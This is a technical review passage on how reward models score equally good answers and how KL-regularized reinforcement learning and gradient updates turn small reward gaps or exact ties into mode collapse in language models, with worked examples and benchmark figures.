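Answers that name a tennis player are easy to sort into classes, but metaphors and stories are harder. To automate the sorting, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand according to whether the second added anything useful. Two stories with the same plot and different character names counted as equivalent. Standard measures of similarity, including ones based on shared words, failed to match these labels often enough, so the researchers trained a small language model called DeBERTa as a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs. It matched the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100.

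That classifier read at most 512 tokens, too few for many stories. Li and colleagues trained a newer model, ModernBERT, on the same labels and extended the limit to 8,192 tokens. Its accuracy was 78%, not meaningfully different from the earlier classifier's, because the sampling error on a test of 100 pairs is about four percentage points. GPT-4o and o1-mini, given written instructions for the same task, did worse than both classifiers.

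For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier that reached 89% on 200 examples. That figure isn't comparable to the earlier one, because another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled the mathematics examples. The mathematics classifier also separates solutions by strategy, so two solutions with the same final answer can be in different classes.

Even people can find it unclear whether two responses are distinct. After training a model to give more varied answers, Li and colleagues asked it four times where to shop for a leather wallet. It suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with a different reason the second time. The researchers regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct, but someone who only wanted the name of a shop would count three answers.

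The grouping procedure can compound the classifier's errors. Zhang and colleagues compare each new response with one randomly chosen member of each existing class and put it in the first class that matches, or in a new class if none does. Suppose the classifier wrongly matches two different responses 20% of the time, and the errors are independent. A truly new response compared with five existing classes then has a 67% chance of being wrongly put in one of them (1 − 0.8⁵). This chance grows with the number of classes, so the procedure can badly undercount the distinct answers to prompts that have many good ones. Missed matches inflate the count by splitting one idea into several classes.

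### Scoring every one-word answer

For very short answers, researchers can score every possible response instead of sampling. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for reward models built on Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3.

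Their lists of top-scoring tokens make it possible to count the near-maximal set for two reward models from the same developer. The counts below treat different capitalizations and spacings of a word as one class:

| Tolerance | Gemma-based model (2B) | Llama-based model (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 (β = 0.05) | 1: love | 1: freedom |
| 0.25 | 2: love, felicity | 3: freedom, love, life |
| 0.5 | 5: adds sonder, wonder, hope | 4: adds connection |
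| A tenth of the spread (about 1.4 and 1.5) | at least 9 | at least 11 |

So the same reward model has one best answer or at least nine, depending on the tolerance. The count also depends on how responses are grouped. The nine words for the Gemma-based model include "felicity", "bliss" and "joy", and treating those three as a single idea reduces the count to seven.

Only a tiny part of the vocabulary scores near the maximum, even with a generous tolerance. In all ten reward models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far higher. For the Gemma-based model, the score for "love" was about seven standard deviations above the average token's. Which tokens score near the maximum also depends heavily on the reward model. Christian and colleagues found that the ten models' rankings of the tokens were positively correlated but varied widely, and the two models in the table have different top-scoring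 tokens even though they share a developer.

A few different words tie exactly. For example, "bliss" and "joy" both scored 3.922 with the Gemma-based model. Its scores above 4 are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the hardware rounded them. This rounding acts as a very small, unintended tolerance for treating scores as tied.

These counts show which answers score nearly alike, but not whether they should, since people don't agree on whether love is greater than freedom. One-word answers also leave out phrasing, which matters a lot in a poem or story. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for longer creative responses. The closest substitute is a set of factual questions with several right answers, where we know in advance which responses are equally correct. It is an imperfect substitute because people who agree that red and green are both colours of the rainbow may still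 disagree about which of two metaphors is better.

### The "Ties" test in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues built such a set, called "Ties", as one of the six parts of their benchmark. They wrote its 102 prompts by hand with some help from AI models. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and countless wrong ones. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

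The test measures accuracy and margin. A reward model passes a prompt on accuracy if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one. It passes on margin if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Accuracy makes up 60% of the "Ties" score and margin 40%. Since "Ties" is one of six equally weighted parts of the benchmark, margin contributes less than 7% of the overall score.

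Skywork V1 would fail the Wimbledon question on both measures, because Farah scores below Sock. But a reward model can pass both and still score correct answers far apart. Suppose the scores of the seven colours range from 1 to 5, and the best wrong answer scores −3.5. The model passes because the lowest-scoring colour beats the best wrong answer by 4.5, which is more than the 4-point range among the colours. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 4 gives the top colour odds of 55 to 1 over the bottom one.

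Malik and colleagues' reason for the margin is that, if it holds, training pushes the policy towards correct answers more strongly than towards one particular correct answer. That reasoning works while the policy still makes mistakes. Once the policy nearly always names a real colour, most of the remaining differences in score are between correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues make the related objection that common training algorithms learn from the difference between a score and a baseline, so oversensitivity within the margin can still affect what the policy learns.

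Scores on "Ties" vary a lot, even among reward models that do well overall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score in the benchmark's published results, 84.1, and scored 81.2 on "Ties". LMUnit, a language-model judge built on Llama 3.1 70B, scored 90.6 on "Ties" and 80.5 overall. Training data can also make a large difference. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the best one scored 62.4 on "Ties" with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both combined. Combining the datasets helped less with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the scores were 69.1, 71.1 and 76.4. Because the "Ties" score mixes accuracy with margin, it doesn't show how much of any gain came from treating correct answers more equally.

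### Specificity of four reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues re-scored "Ties" in a way that separates the two abilities. They assumed that all correct answers to a prompt are equally good and all wrong answers equally bad, then compared responses pair by pair. To put the reward models on a common scale, they normalized the scores for each prompt and used a tolerance of 10% of the spread. The last two columns give results on the benchmark's original measures:

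| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Original accuracy | Original margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 99.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 88.2% | 46.1% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% |

The four reward models, all from 2024 or 2025, nearly always scored a correct answer clearly above a wrong one, but their scores for more than half of the supposedly tied pairs differed by more than a tenth of the spread. Skywork V1 shows this most clearly, with almost perfect discrimination but a specificity of 42.4%. ArmoRM was worst on both measures.

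Under the uniform noise model, a specificity of 42.4% at the 10% tolerance would mean that equally good answers were scattered over about two fifths of the prompt's range of scores. The researchers chose this tolerance because it gave the strongest results for the unmodified scores in most settings, so it was not unusually harsh.

The specificity figures include pairs of wrong answers, which may not be true ties. "Pink" is arguably a better attempt at a colour of the rainbow than "table", and a reward model that scores it higher loses specificity for a defensible judgment. A prompt with seven right answers and 14 wrong ones has 91 pairs of wrong answers and only 21 pairs of right ones. The near-maximal count depends mainly on the right answers, and specificity for those alone could be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

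## How the training objective turns a small gap into a large preference

When a reward model gives two equally good answers different scores, the training objective determines how much more often the policy should give one than the other. Suppose that training works perfectly and reaches the best trade-off between expected reward and the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues write this optimal policy, π*, as

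π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for response y, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the optimum, write the objective for any policy π as the average, over its own responses, of

r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. If we substitute this for r(y), the reference model cancels out and the objective becomes

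β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the only optimum. Any other policy falls short of the best possible value by β times its divergence from π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses this identity to compare imperfect policies.

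Z also cancels when we compare two responses, a and b, to the same prompt:

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

The optimal policy's preference between two responses is therefore the reference model's preference plus the gap in scores divided by β.

### Unequal scores, unequal probabilities, or both

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that the optimal policy is often collapsed. If so, more computing power or a better optimizer would not restore the missing variety.

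If the reference model gives two responses equally often, the optimal odds are exp(δ/β) to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one. With a gap δ of 0.1 and β at 0.001, the odds are e^100 to 1, or about 2.7 × 10^43 to 1, so nobody would ever see the lower-scoring response.

If the scores are equal instead, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds, whatever the value of β. For example, if the reference model compares time to a river 15 times as often as to a candle, so does the optimal policy. Lowering β makes bad answers rarer, but it doesn't change the ratio between a common good answer and an equally good rare one.

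In Dymetman's example with five possible answers, the reference model gives the three correct ones 10%, 22% and 18% of the time and the two wrong ones 25% each. As β approaches zero, the wrong answers' probabilities fall toward zero and the correct ones approach 20%, 44% and 36%, keeping their original proportions to one another. When β is exactly zero, the training objective no longer preserves those proportions.

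When both the scores and the reference probabilities differ, they can pull in opposite directions. The two responses are equally likely under the optimal policy when

β = (difference in scores) / (difference in log reference probabilities).

In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, one response scores 0.75 and has a log reference probability of −4.05. Another scores 1.0 but is rarer, at −5.95. The optimal policy gives both equally often when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. It favors the common response above that value and the higher-scoring one below it. At β = 0.15, the common response leads by about 1.3 to 1. The higher-scoring response leads by 1.8 to 1 at 0.10 and by about ten billion to 1 at 0.01. The researchers' proposed remedy, MARA, adjusts the scores of good responses so that the optimal policy gives them all equally often.

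They checked the formula in simulations small enough for training to get close to the optimum. The policy was a list of probabilities for 100 tokens, all equal at the start, and training ran for 3,000 steps with 32 samples per step. In the example above, the preferred response switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. When the reference model was neutral between tokens, a low β concentrated probability on the highest-scoring one. A high β spread probability unevenly over more of the good tokens and left more on bad ones. When all the correct tokens had the same score, the policy never favoured the rarer ones at any β from 0.0001 to 0.25.

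### Small compared with β

A gap in scores is small only if it is small compared with β. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic 0.4 above Barbora Strýcová, another correct answer to the Wimbledon question. If the reference model named them equally often and no one else, the optimal policy would divide its answers like this:

| β | Odds for Djokovic | Djokovic's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
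| 0.1 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 2.4 × 10^17 to 1 | practically 100% |

At β = 1, the policy's 60% equals the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A smaller β exaggerates that preference by raising its odds to the power 1/β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of a population in which 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer the other. At β = 0.1, those 4-to-1 odds become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1.

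The same happens to very weak preferences. If 51% of readers prefer a river metaphor to a candle metaphor and the reward model reproduces that figure exactly, the reward gap is only 0.04. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy still uses the river 55 times as often. So the objective turns near-indifference into a strong preference even when the reward model is perfectly calibrated.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. ArmoRM scored Djokovic only 0.010 above Simona Halep. At β = 0.01, that gap gives odds of 2.7 to 1, whereas Skywork V1's gap of 0.4 gives the far higher odds in the table. These figures apply to raw scores, and standard-deviation normalization changes the scale.

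### A different penalty

The usual penalty, known as reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Forward KL has a reputation for preserving variety, since it heavily penalizes a policy for dropping anything the reference model often produces. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its optimum as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal scores have the same denominator, so their odds are again the reference model's. Forward KL therefore does no more than reverse KL to help the rarer of two tied answers.

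The difference is large when the scores are unequal. If Djokovic and Strýcová are the only two answers and are equally common in the reference model, solving for Λ gives odds of 1.5 to 1 at β = 1, 8 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 80 to 1 at β = 0.01. The odds grow roughly in proportion to 1/β rather than exponentially. At β = 0.01, Strýcová would still appear about once in 81 answers, while under reverse KL that answer would practically never appear.

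GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that variety depends mainly on β, the scores and the reference probabilities, and much less on the type of KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues instead that researchers have neglected the divergence as a way to preserve diversity. For near-ties, the calculation above partly supports both views. Forward KL leaves the runner-up some probability, but a user who asks ten times would probably still see only one name. The distinction can also blur in practice, because GRPO's way of estimating the penalty may approximate forward KL even when its users intend reverse KL.

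### One idea, many phrasings

The formula compares individual responses, but mode collapse concerns semantic classes. A river metaphor can take thousands of forms, each with its own probability and score. To get a class's probability under the optimal policy, we add up the probabilities of its phrasings. The result is proportional to

(reference probability of the class) × (average of exp(r/β) within the class),

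where the average weights each phrasing by how often the reference model uses it.

This average can differ between two classes that have the same average score. Suppose the reference model produces four metaphors equally often. Two use a river and both score 2.00, while two use a candle and score 2.10 and 1.90. The two classes have the same average score and the same reference probability. At β = 1, the optimal policy uses them almost equally often. At β = 0.05 it uses the candle 3.8 times as often as the river, and at β = 0.01 about 11,000 times as often, nearly always in the phrasing that scores 2.10. A small β favors the class with more varied scores because it gives most of the weight to that class's highest-scoring phrasing.

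Reference probabilities also complicate comparisons between single responses. If the tokens of two 200-token responses differ in log probability by 0.05 on average, the responses differ by 10 in total, which offsets a score gap of 0.1 at β = 0.01. The figure of 10^43 requires exactly equal reference probabilities, which are therefore unusual for long responses. Equal probabilities are more plausible for whole classes of responses, where the differences between phrasings partly average out.

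*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the formula to whole strategies for solving a problem and assigns each strategy one fixed reward. This approximation is reasonable over the limited stretch of training that the paper's proof covers, because the mix of responses within each strategy hardly changes. If training continues and the policy learns which phrasings score best, a single reward per strategy no longer describes what the policy is optimizing.

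### How small β is in practice

GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value of β, which is true of training on answers that a program can check. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that β in such work with GRPO fell from 0.04 to 0.001, and then in several cases to zero, because with a fixed rule there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. But a rule usually gives correct answers exactly the same reward, so there is no gap for a small β to magnify.

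Penalties tend to be stronger when the scores come from people's preferences. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried three values and found that 0.03 worked best. At β = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 gives odds of 7.4 to 1, which is a clear preference but far below 10^43. There are exceptions, such as the 0.001 that Li and colleagues used with a reward model on open-ended prompts. On a wide scale like Skywork V1's, where two correct answers can be 6.9 apart, even β = 0.1 gives odds of about 10^30 to 1.

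The stated β can also understate how strongly training favors the higher-scoring response. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, which restarts the penalty from zero. Each round then multiplies the odds by another exp(δ/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that i rounds have the same optimum as a single round with a penalty of β/i, so five rounds at β = 0.05 are equivalent to one at 0.01.

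A KL penalty does not always prevent mode collapse in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but it only rules out probabilities of exactly zero. It allows a response to have a probability of one in 10^43, which no user could distinguish from zero.

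### When the network cannot reach the optimum

The argument so far assumes that the language model can represent π* exactly. A real network may be unable to give every good answer without sometimes producing a bad one. Dymetman argues that a small β then favours concentrating probability on some answers over others with identical scores.

Dymetman compares two policies for his five-answer example. A varied policy is correct 93% of the time and divides its correct answers in the reference model's proportions. A concentrated policy is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The concentrated policy earns 0.05 more reward, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.78 higher. When β is below about 0.064, the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty. The true optimum would score higher than both, but a network that can't represent it may do best by repeating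 an answer it reliably gets right. The example uses a toy model that generates tokens in sequence, so how strongly this affects large language models remains an open question.

### Training that stops early

The strongest reply to GX-Chen and colleagues is that real training stops long before the optimum. Natural policy gradient, an idealized algorithm, shows the effect of stopping early. Without a penalty, each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(η · r), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After k steps, a gap of δ has multiplied the reference model's odds by exp(kηδ). This is the same as the optimum with β = 1/(kη), so a short run behaves like a run with a strong penalty. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) similarly proves that when the penalty is strong, the optimum is equivalent to a single natural-gradient step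 with a learning rate of 1/β.

If kη is 20, for example, the run acts like β = 0.05. A gap of 0.4 then gives odds of about 3,000 to 1, while a gap of 0.01 gives only 1.2 to 1. Early stopping keeps the closest near-ties nearly even because they take the longest to resolve, but it does much less for equally good answers that the reward model scores far apart. With a penalty added, the preference levels off at δ/β, so the outcome depends roughly on whichever is larger, β or 1/(kη).

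The objective also provides little pressure to resolve a near-tie. The scores for the cat names Miso and Pepper differ by 0.01, so the optimal policy at β = 0.005 chooses Miso 88% of the time. But an even split lowers the objective by only 0.002 from its optimum, a difference that noise in a sampled update could easily hide.

Early stopping limits how far a policy moves overall, but not which preferences it changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Going from an even choice among ten answers to always giving one of them adds 2.3 nats. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples adds 5.9, and they found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than this kind of selection. A run can therefore stop well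 short of the optimum and still have moved far enough to always give the same one of ten tied answers.

Ackermann and colleagues provide evidence that the optimum does not reliably predict what happens in real runs. They trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate, larger reward model to judge the summaries. If training reached the optimum, replacing the reference model several times should have worked like lowering β, but it worked better than any β they tried. With these replacements, the model's summaries beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for ordinary GRPO.

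GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments with language models are consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 real chat prompts using a Skywork reward model, then drew ten responses to each of a separate set of open-ended prompts. The original model gave 4.01 distinct responses on average, compared with 3.96 after training with GRPO and 3.88 after training with RLOO, a similar algorithm. With standard errors of about 0.25, the experiment could not rule out a modest decline, but it did rule out a collapse to one answer. However, a measure of how much the responses differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average training score rose from 10.94 to 14.80 with GRPO and 15.56 with RLOO, so the policies had learned a good deal from the reward model.

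The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), says that the objective causes collapse whatever algorithm optimizes it. That fairly describes the optimum when β is small, but these policies kept nearly all of their distinct answers. The formula more reliably predicts which response training will favour than how strongly a finished model will favour it.

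In another of their experiments, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, the optimal policy under the formula would have kept the original model's odds between the two numbers. Instead, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured, but sometimes 2. A reward gap cannot explain this collapse, because the rewards were equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such drift to updates that reinforce an answer in proportion to how often the policy already gives it.

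## How gradient updates treat exact ties

When a policy drops one of two answers that earn the same reward, the cause can't be a difference in reward, so it may be the updates. Sinha and colleagues start with a simplified policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Each answer i has one adjustable number, its logit z_i, and a probability p_i proportional to e^(z_i) (a softmax policy). Training follows the gradient of expected reward in infinitely small steps (gradient flow), so it involves no randomness.

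Raising z_i moves probability to answer i from all the others. Expected reward then rises at the rate p_i·a_i, where a_i is the answer's advantage, its reward minus the policy's average reward. Each logit therefore moves at that rate, which gives their Theorem 3.1:

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j.

Two answers with equal rewards have equal advantages, but their probabilities can differ. Suppose both have an advantage of 0.4, and the policy gives one 40% of the time and the other 20%. Their logits rise at rates of 0.16 and 0.08 (probability times advantage), so the gap between them widens. If both answers were worse than average, the more common one's logit would fall faster and the gap would shrink.

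Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one answer is unavoidable under any optimization algorithm, even when rewards are equal. Their theorem is correct, but the conclusion follows from it only with further conditions.

### Mistakes drive the collapse

If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the update leaves the policy unchanged. The same is true once a policy gives only correct answers, however it divides its probability among them. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* about training with a checker that returns 1 or 0. The exact gradient can break a tie only if the policy still sometimes gives a worse answer.

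The smallest example has three answers. Suppose the cat names Miso and Pepper each earn 1, "Cat" earns 0, and there is no KL penalty. The average reward is 1 − p₃, where p₃ is the probability of "Cat", so both good names have an advantage of exactly p₃. Let D be log(p₁/p₂), Miso's lead over Pepper. The theorem gives

dD/dt = (p₁ − p₂)·p₃,

while the logit of "Cat" falls at the rate p₃·(1 − p₃). If u = −z₃ measures how far that logit has fallen, dividing one rate by the other gives

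dD/du = (p₁ − p₂)/(p₁ + p₂) = tanh(D/2).

The function tanh(x) is 0 at x = 0 and approaches 1 as x grows. If Miso and Pepper start exactly tied, they stay tied. If Miso starts ahead, its lead grows, and eventually D rises by about one unit for each unit that the logit of "Cat" falls.

But that logit falls more and more slowly, because the policy makes fewer and fewer mistakes to learn from. In the long run, p₃ shrinks like 1/(2t), u grows like half the logarithm of t, and the odds of Miso over Pepper grow like the square root of t. Here is one run, with time measured as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate:

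| "Cat" | Miso | Pepper | Odds, Miso to Pepper | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.0 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 69% | 21% | 3.2 to 1 | 7 |
| 1% | 88% | 11% | 8.1 to 1 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% | 23 to 1 | 540 |

The probability of "Pepper" rises slightly at first, while "Cat" still has plenty of probability to lose. It then falls, even though the advantage of "Pepper" is always positive.

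This is much slower than the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe. Their argument allows the winner's advantage to stay constant, but the best answers' advantage shrinks towards zero as the policy improves. In the example, the better-placed answer eventually wins, but going from a ratio of 8:1 to 23:1 takes almost eight times as much training as reaching 8:1.

The starting error rate also matters. If "Cat" began at 1% instead of 40%, with Miso still twice as common as Pepper, 61 units of training would move the odds from 2:1 to only about 2.3:1. So this model predicts the strongest concentration on prompts that the policy often gets wrong at first. Real training may differ, as Lochab and colleagues cite work by Plyusov and others (2026) that found the strongest concentration on easy prompts.

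Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had already described the basic effect in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. They studied bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions and receives a reward. In a remark on ties, they show that if two actions have the same above-average reward, the expected update always increases the lead of the more probable one, by at least some constant divided by the number of updates so far. These increases become tiny, but their sum grows without limit, which agrees with the square-root growth above.

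Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find that under GRPO with standard-deviation normalization, the good answer with the highest initial probability also eventually takes over. In the three-answer example, normalization moves the policy along the same path faster, so the odds are still 8.1 to 1 when "Cat" reaches 1%. The policy's error rate falls like 1/t², and the odds grow in proportion to time instead of its square root.

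### A different gradient leaves ties alone

The tie-breaking comes from the factor p_i in the update, and not every algorithm has it. In the idealized natural policy gradient, each logit moves by its advantage alone. The log-ratio of two answers then changes at the rate

a_i − a_j = r_i − r_j,

which is zero for a tie. Miso would stay exactly twice as common as Pepper while "Cat" disappeared, leaving the policy at 67% Miso and 33% Pepper.

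Sinha and colleagues' abstract gives this second law, in which log-ratios evolve linearly with the difference in reward, rather than the one in Theorem 3.1. Both laws eventually favour the better answer when rewards differ. They differ for tied answers, where the law in the abstract predicts no collapse. This contradicts the abstract's claim that collapse doesn't depend on the optimization algorithm.

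Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection. In the standard equation for natural selection, a type's share of the population grows at a rate set by how far its fitness exceeds the average, so two equally fit types keep their ratio, however rare one of them is. Natural-gradient updates follow the same law, but ordinary gradient ascent on logits adds an extra factor that favors the more common type.

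*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves a more general version of the natural-gradient result. When answers tie, many policies may be optimal, and the natural-gradient flow converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. For a single prompt, that policy drops the worse answers and keeps the best ones in their original proportions.

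That proof assumes exact gradients. When the algorithm estimates them from sampled answers, a natural-gradient method can be less safe than an ordinary one. *Small steps no more* (2025) describes a known failure in which the updates are so aggressive that, with some probability, the policy commits to one action before trying the others enough, even if that action is worse. A method that can commit to a worse answer can also commit to one of two equal answers. According to Mei and colleagues, subtracting the policy's average reward makes the updates less aggressive and restores convergence to the best action.

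Both laws also assume that each answer has its own logit. In a language model, answers share parameters, so an update that makes one answer less likely can also make similar answers less likely. If "Pepper" shared more features with "Cat" than "Miso" did, training against "Cat" could favour "Miso" even if "Pepper" and "Miso" started out equally likely.

Shared features can outweigh real differences in reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which four actions, with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, are represented by only two features. From some starting points, exact gradient ascent gets stuck at the action worth 8. So although ordinary gradient updates favor the more common of two tied answers, similarity to other answers could reverse that advantage in a real network.

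### The KL penalty pulls back

Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of KL regularization, as long as the objective remains expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective, so this condition excludes KL-regularized training. Later in the paper, they say more cautiously that such penalties only work against collapse and soften its effects.

For the exact gradient, a penalty does more than soften. The penalized objective has a single optimum, at which tied answers have the reference model's odds. Suppose that "Cat" has practically disappeared and only the two good names remain. The log-odds then change at the rate

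dD/dt = −2β·p₁·p₂·(D − D_ref),

where D_ref is the log-odds in the reference model. Any lead that Miso has gained beyond its original one shrinks back. The push towards collapse fades as mistakes become rare, while the pull of the penalty doesn't depend on mistakes.

With a small β, however, the return to the original odds can take longer than the training run. When "Cat" is at 1% in the table, the odds are 8.1 to 1 and the push increases D at a rate of about 0.0077. If the reference model is the starting policy, a penalty with β = 0.05 would pull D back at about 0.015, twice as fast. With β = 0.001, the pull would be only 0.0003, and the lead would keep growing. A run that stopped around then would look collapsed, even though its objective is highest at the original odds of 2 to 1.

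Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. For exact ties, the bonus pulls the policy towards an even split instead of the reference model's odds. The optimum gives the correct answers equal shares and leaves each wrong answer a tiny probability. Lochab and colleagues omit that tiny probability when they present the even split among correct answers as the unique optimum for a small enough bonus.

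Sinha and colleagues' experiments show that an entropy bonus may not be enough in practice. In one experiment, a policy moves across a grid to one of two destinations with equal rewards, with 35 paths leading to A and seven to B. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both destinations early in training but ended up going to A nearly every time. The bonus explains part of this preference because it favors spreading probability evenly over all 42 paths, which would lead to A 83% of the time. The rest of the preference is consistent with the feedback loop. An idea that a language model can phrase in many ways may have a similar advantage over an equally good idea with few phrasings.

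In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on puzzles with many valid solutions. Each valid solution earned a reward of 1, and a KL penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from the original. Across three types of puzzle, samples from the trained model covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid solutions. Inverse probability scaling, which divides an answer's reward by that answer's frequency in the group of samples, raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. This is good evidence that the update rule affects variety when rewards are equal. Without figures for the original model, though, we can't tell whether GRPO reduced variety or failed to increase it.

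### Chance in small groups

The answer that the original model gave less often can also win a tie, as happened in some runs of GX-Chen and colleagues' random-number test. An exact gradient would not reverse the order of two tied answers that each have their own logit, but a sampled gradient can.

GRPO estimates the gradient from a group of responses. For the simplified softmax policy, an answer's logit moves by the learning rate multiplied by the answer's advantage and the number of times it appears in the group. Suppose a policy gives Miso and Pepper 40% of the time each and "Cat" 20% of the time, and a group of eight happens to contain four Misos, two Peppers and two "Cats". The mean reward is 0.75, so each good name has an advantage of 0.25. The total advantage is 1.0 for Miso's four copies and 0.5 for Pepper's two. After the update, Miso is slightly more probable, and the next group will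 probably contain more of it.

With those probabilities and groups of eight, about 72% of groups move the odds one way or the other. The rest either contain equal numbers of the two names or contain no "Cat", which makes all advantages zero.

On average, the sampled updates agree with the theorem. A lemma in *VSPO* (2026) shows that, without standard-deviation normalization, the expected push on an answer in a group of G responses is (G − 1)·p_i·a_i. Larger groups make each update a closer estimate of that average, but they don't remove the preference for the common answer. When the answers start out equally likely, the average push on D is zero, so chance determines which answer gets ahead, and the feedback loop then favours that answer.

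Lochab and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with three correct answers, several wrong ones and no KL penalty. When the correct answers started with equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever one happened to appear most often in the early groups, and the policy collapsed onto it. When one correct answer started ahead, its lead widened, as expected. The simulation confirms the mechanism under the theory's own assumptions, with one logit per answer. The random-number test is closer to real use because it uses an actual language model, but it has only two possible answers.

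They also argue that collapse becomes irreversible once an answer is too rare to be sampled. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 7.7% chance of appearing in a group of eight and a 47% chance in a group of 64, so it still turns up regularly and can gain from a lucky group. At one in a million, it would almost never appear, and the policy would have no practical way to bring it back. Their formula for the widening lead treats the advantage of correct answers as fixed within an update. Over a whole run, that advantage shrinks as accuracy improves, so both the sampled drift and the systematic drift slow down.

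The relative odds of two tied answers can keep drifting for two reasons, even if the policy never makes a mistake. First, a checker that makes random errors sometimes marks a correct answer wrong, so even a group of entirely correct answers can contain unequal rewards. Second, if the algorithm reinforces each sampled answer in proportion to its reward without subtracting an average, every positive reward raises the probability of whichever answer was sampled. GRPO avoids the second problem by subtracting the group's mean reward.

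### Convergence proofs that leave out ties

The main proofs about sampled gradient updates assume that there are no exact ties. Mei and colleagues prove that the sampled gradient algorithm for bandits converges to the best action with probability 1, using a small constant learning rate, but they assume that no two actions have the same average reward. Their remark about ties covers only the expected update, and they say that extending it to sampled updates would remove the assumption.

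Later work generalizes the result but still assumes there are no ties. *Small steps no more* proves convergence for any constant learning rate and calls removing the assumption an open question. Lin and colleagues extend the analysis to policies with shared features. Both papers say their results should hold without the assumption. As evidence, *Small steps no more* points out that with exact gradients, the starting points from which a policy ends up divided between tied actions have measure zero, so a randomly chosen start would practically never lead there.

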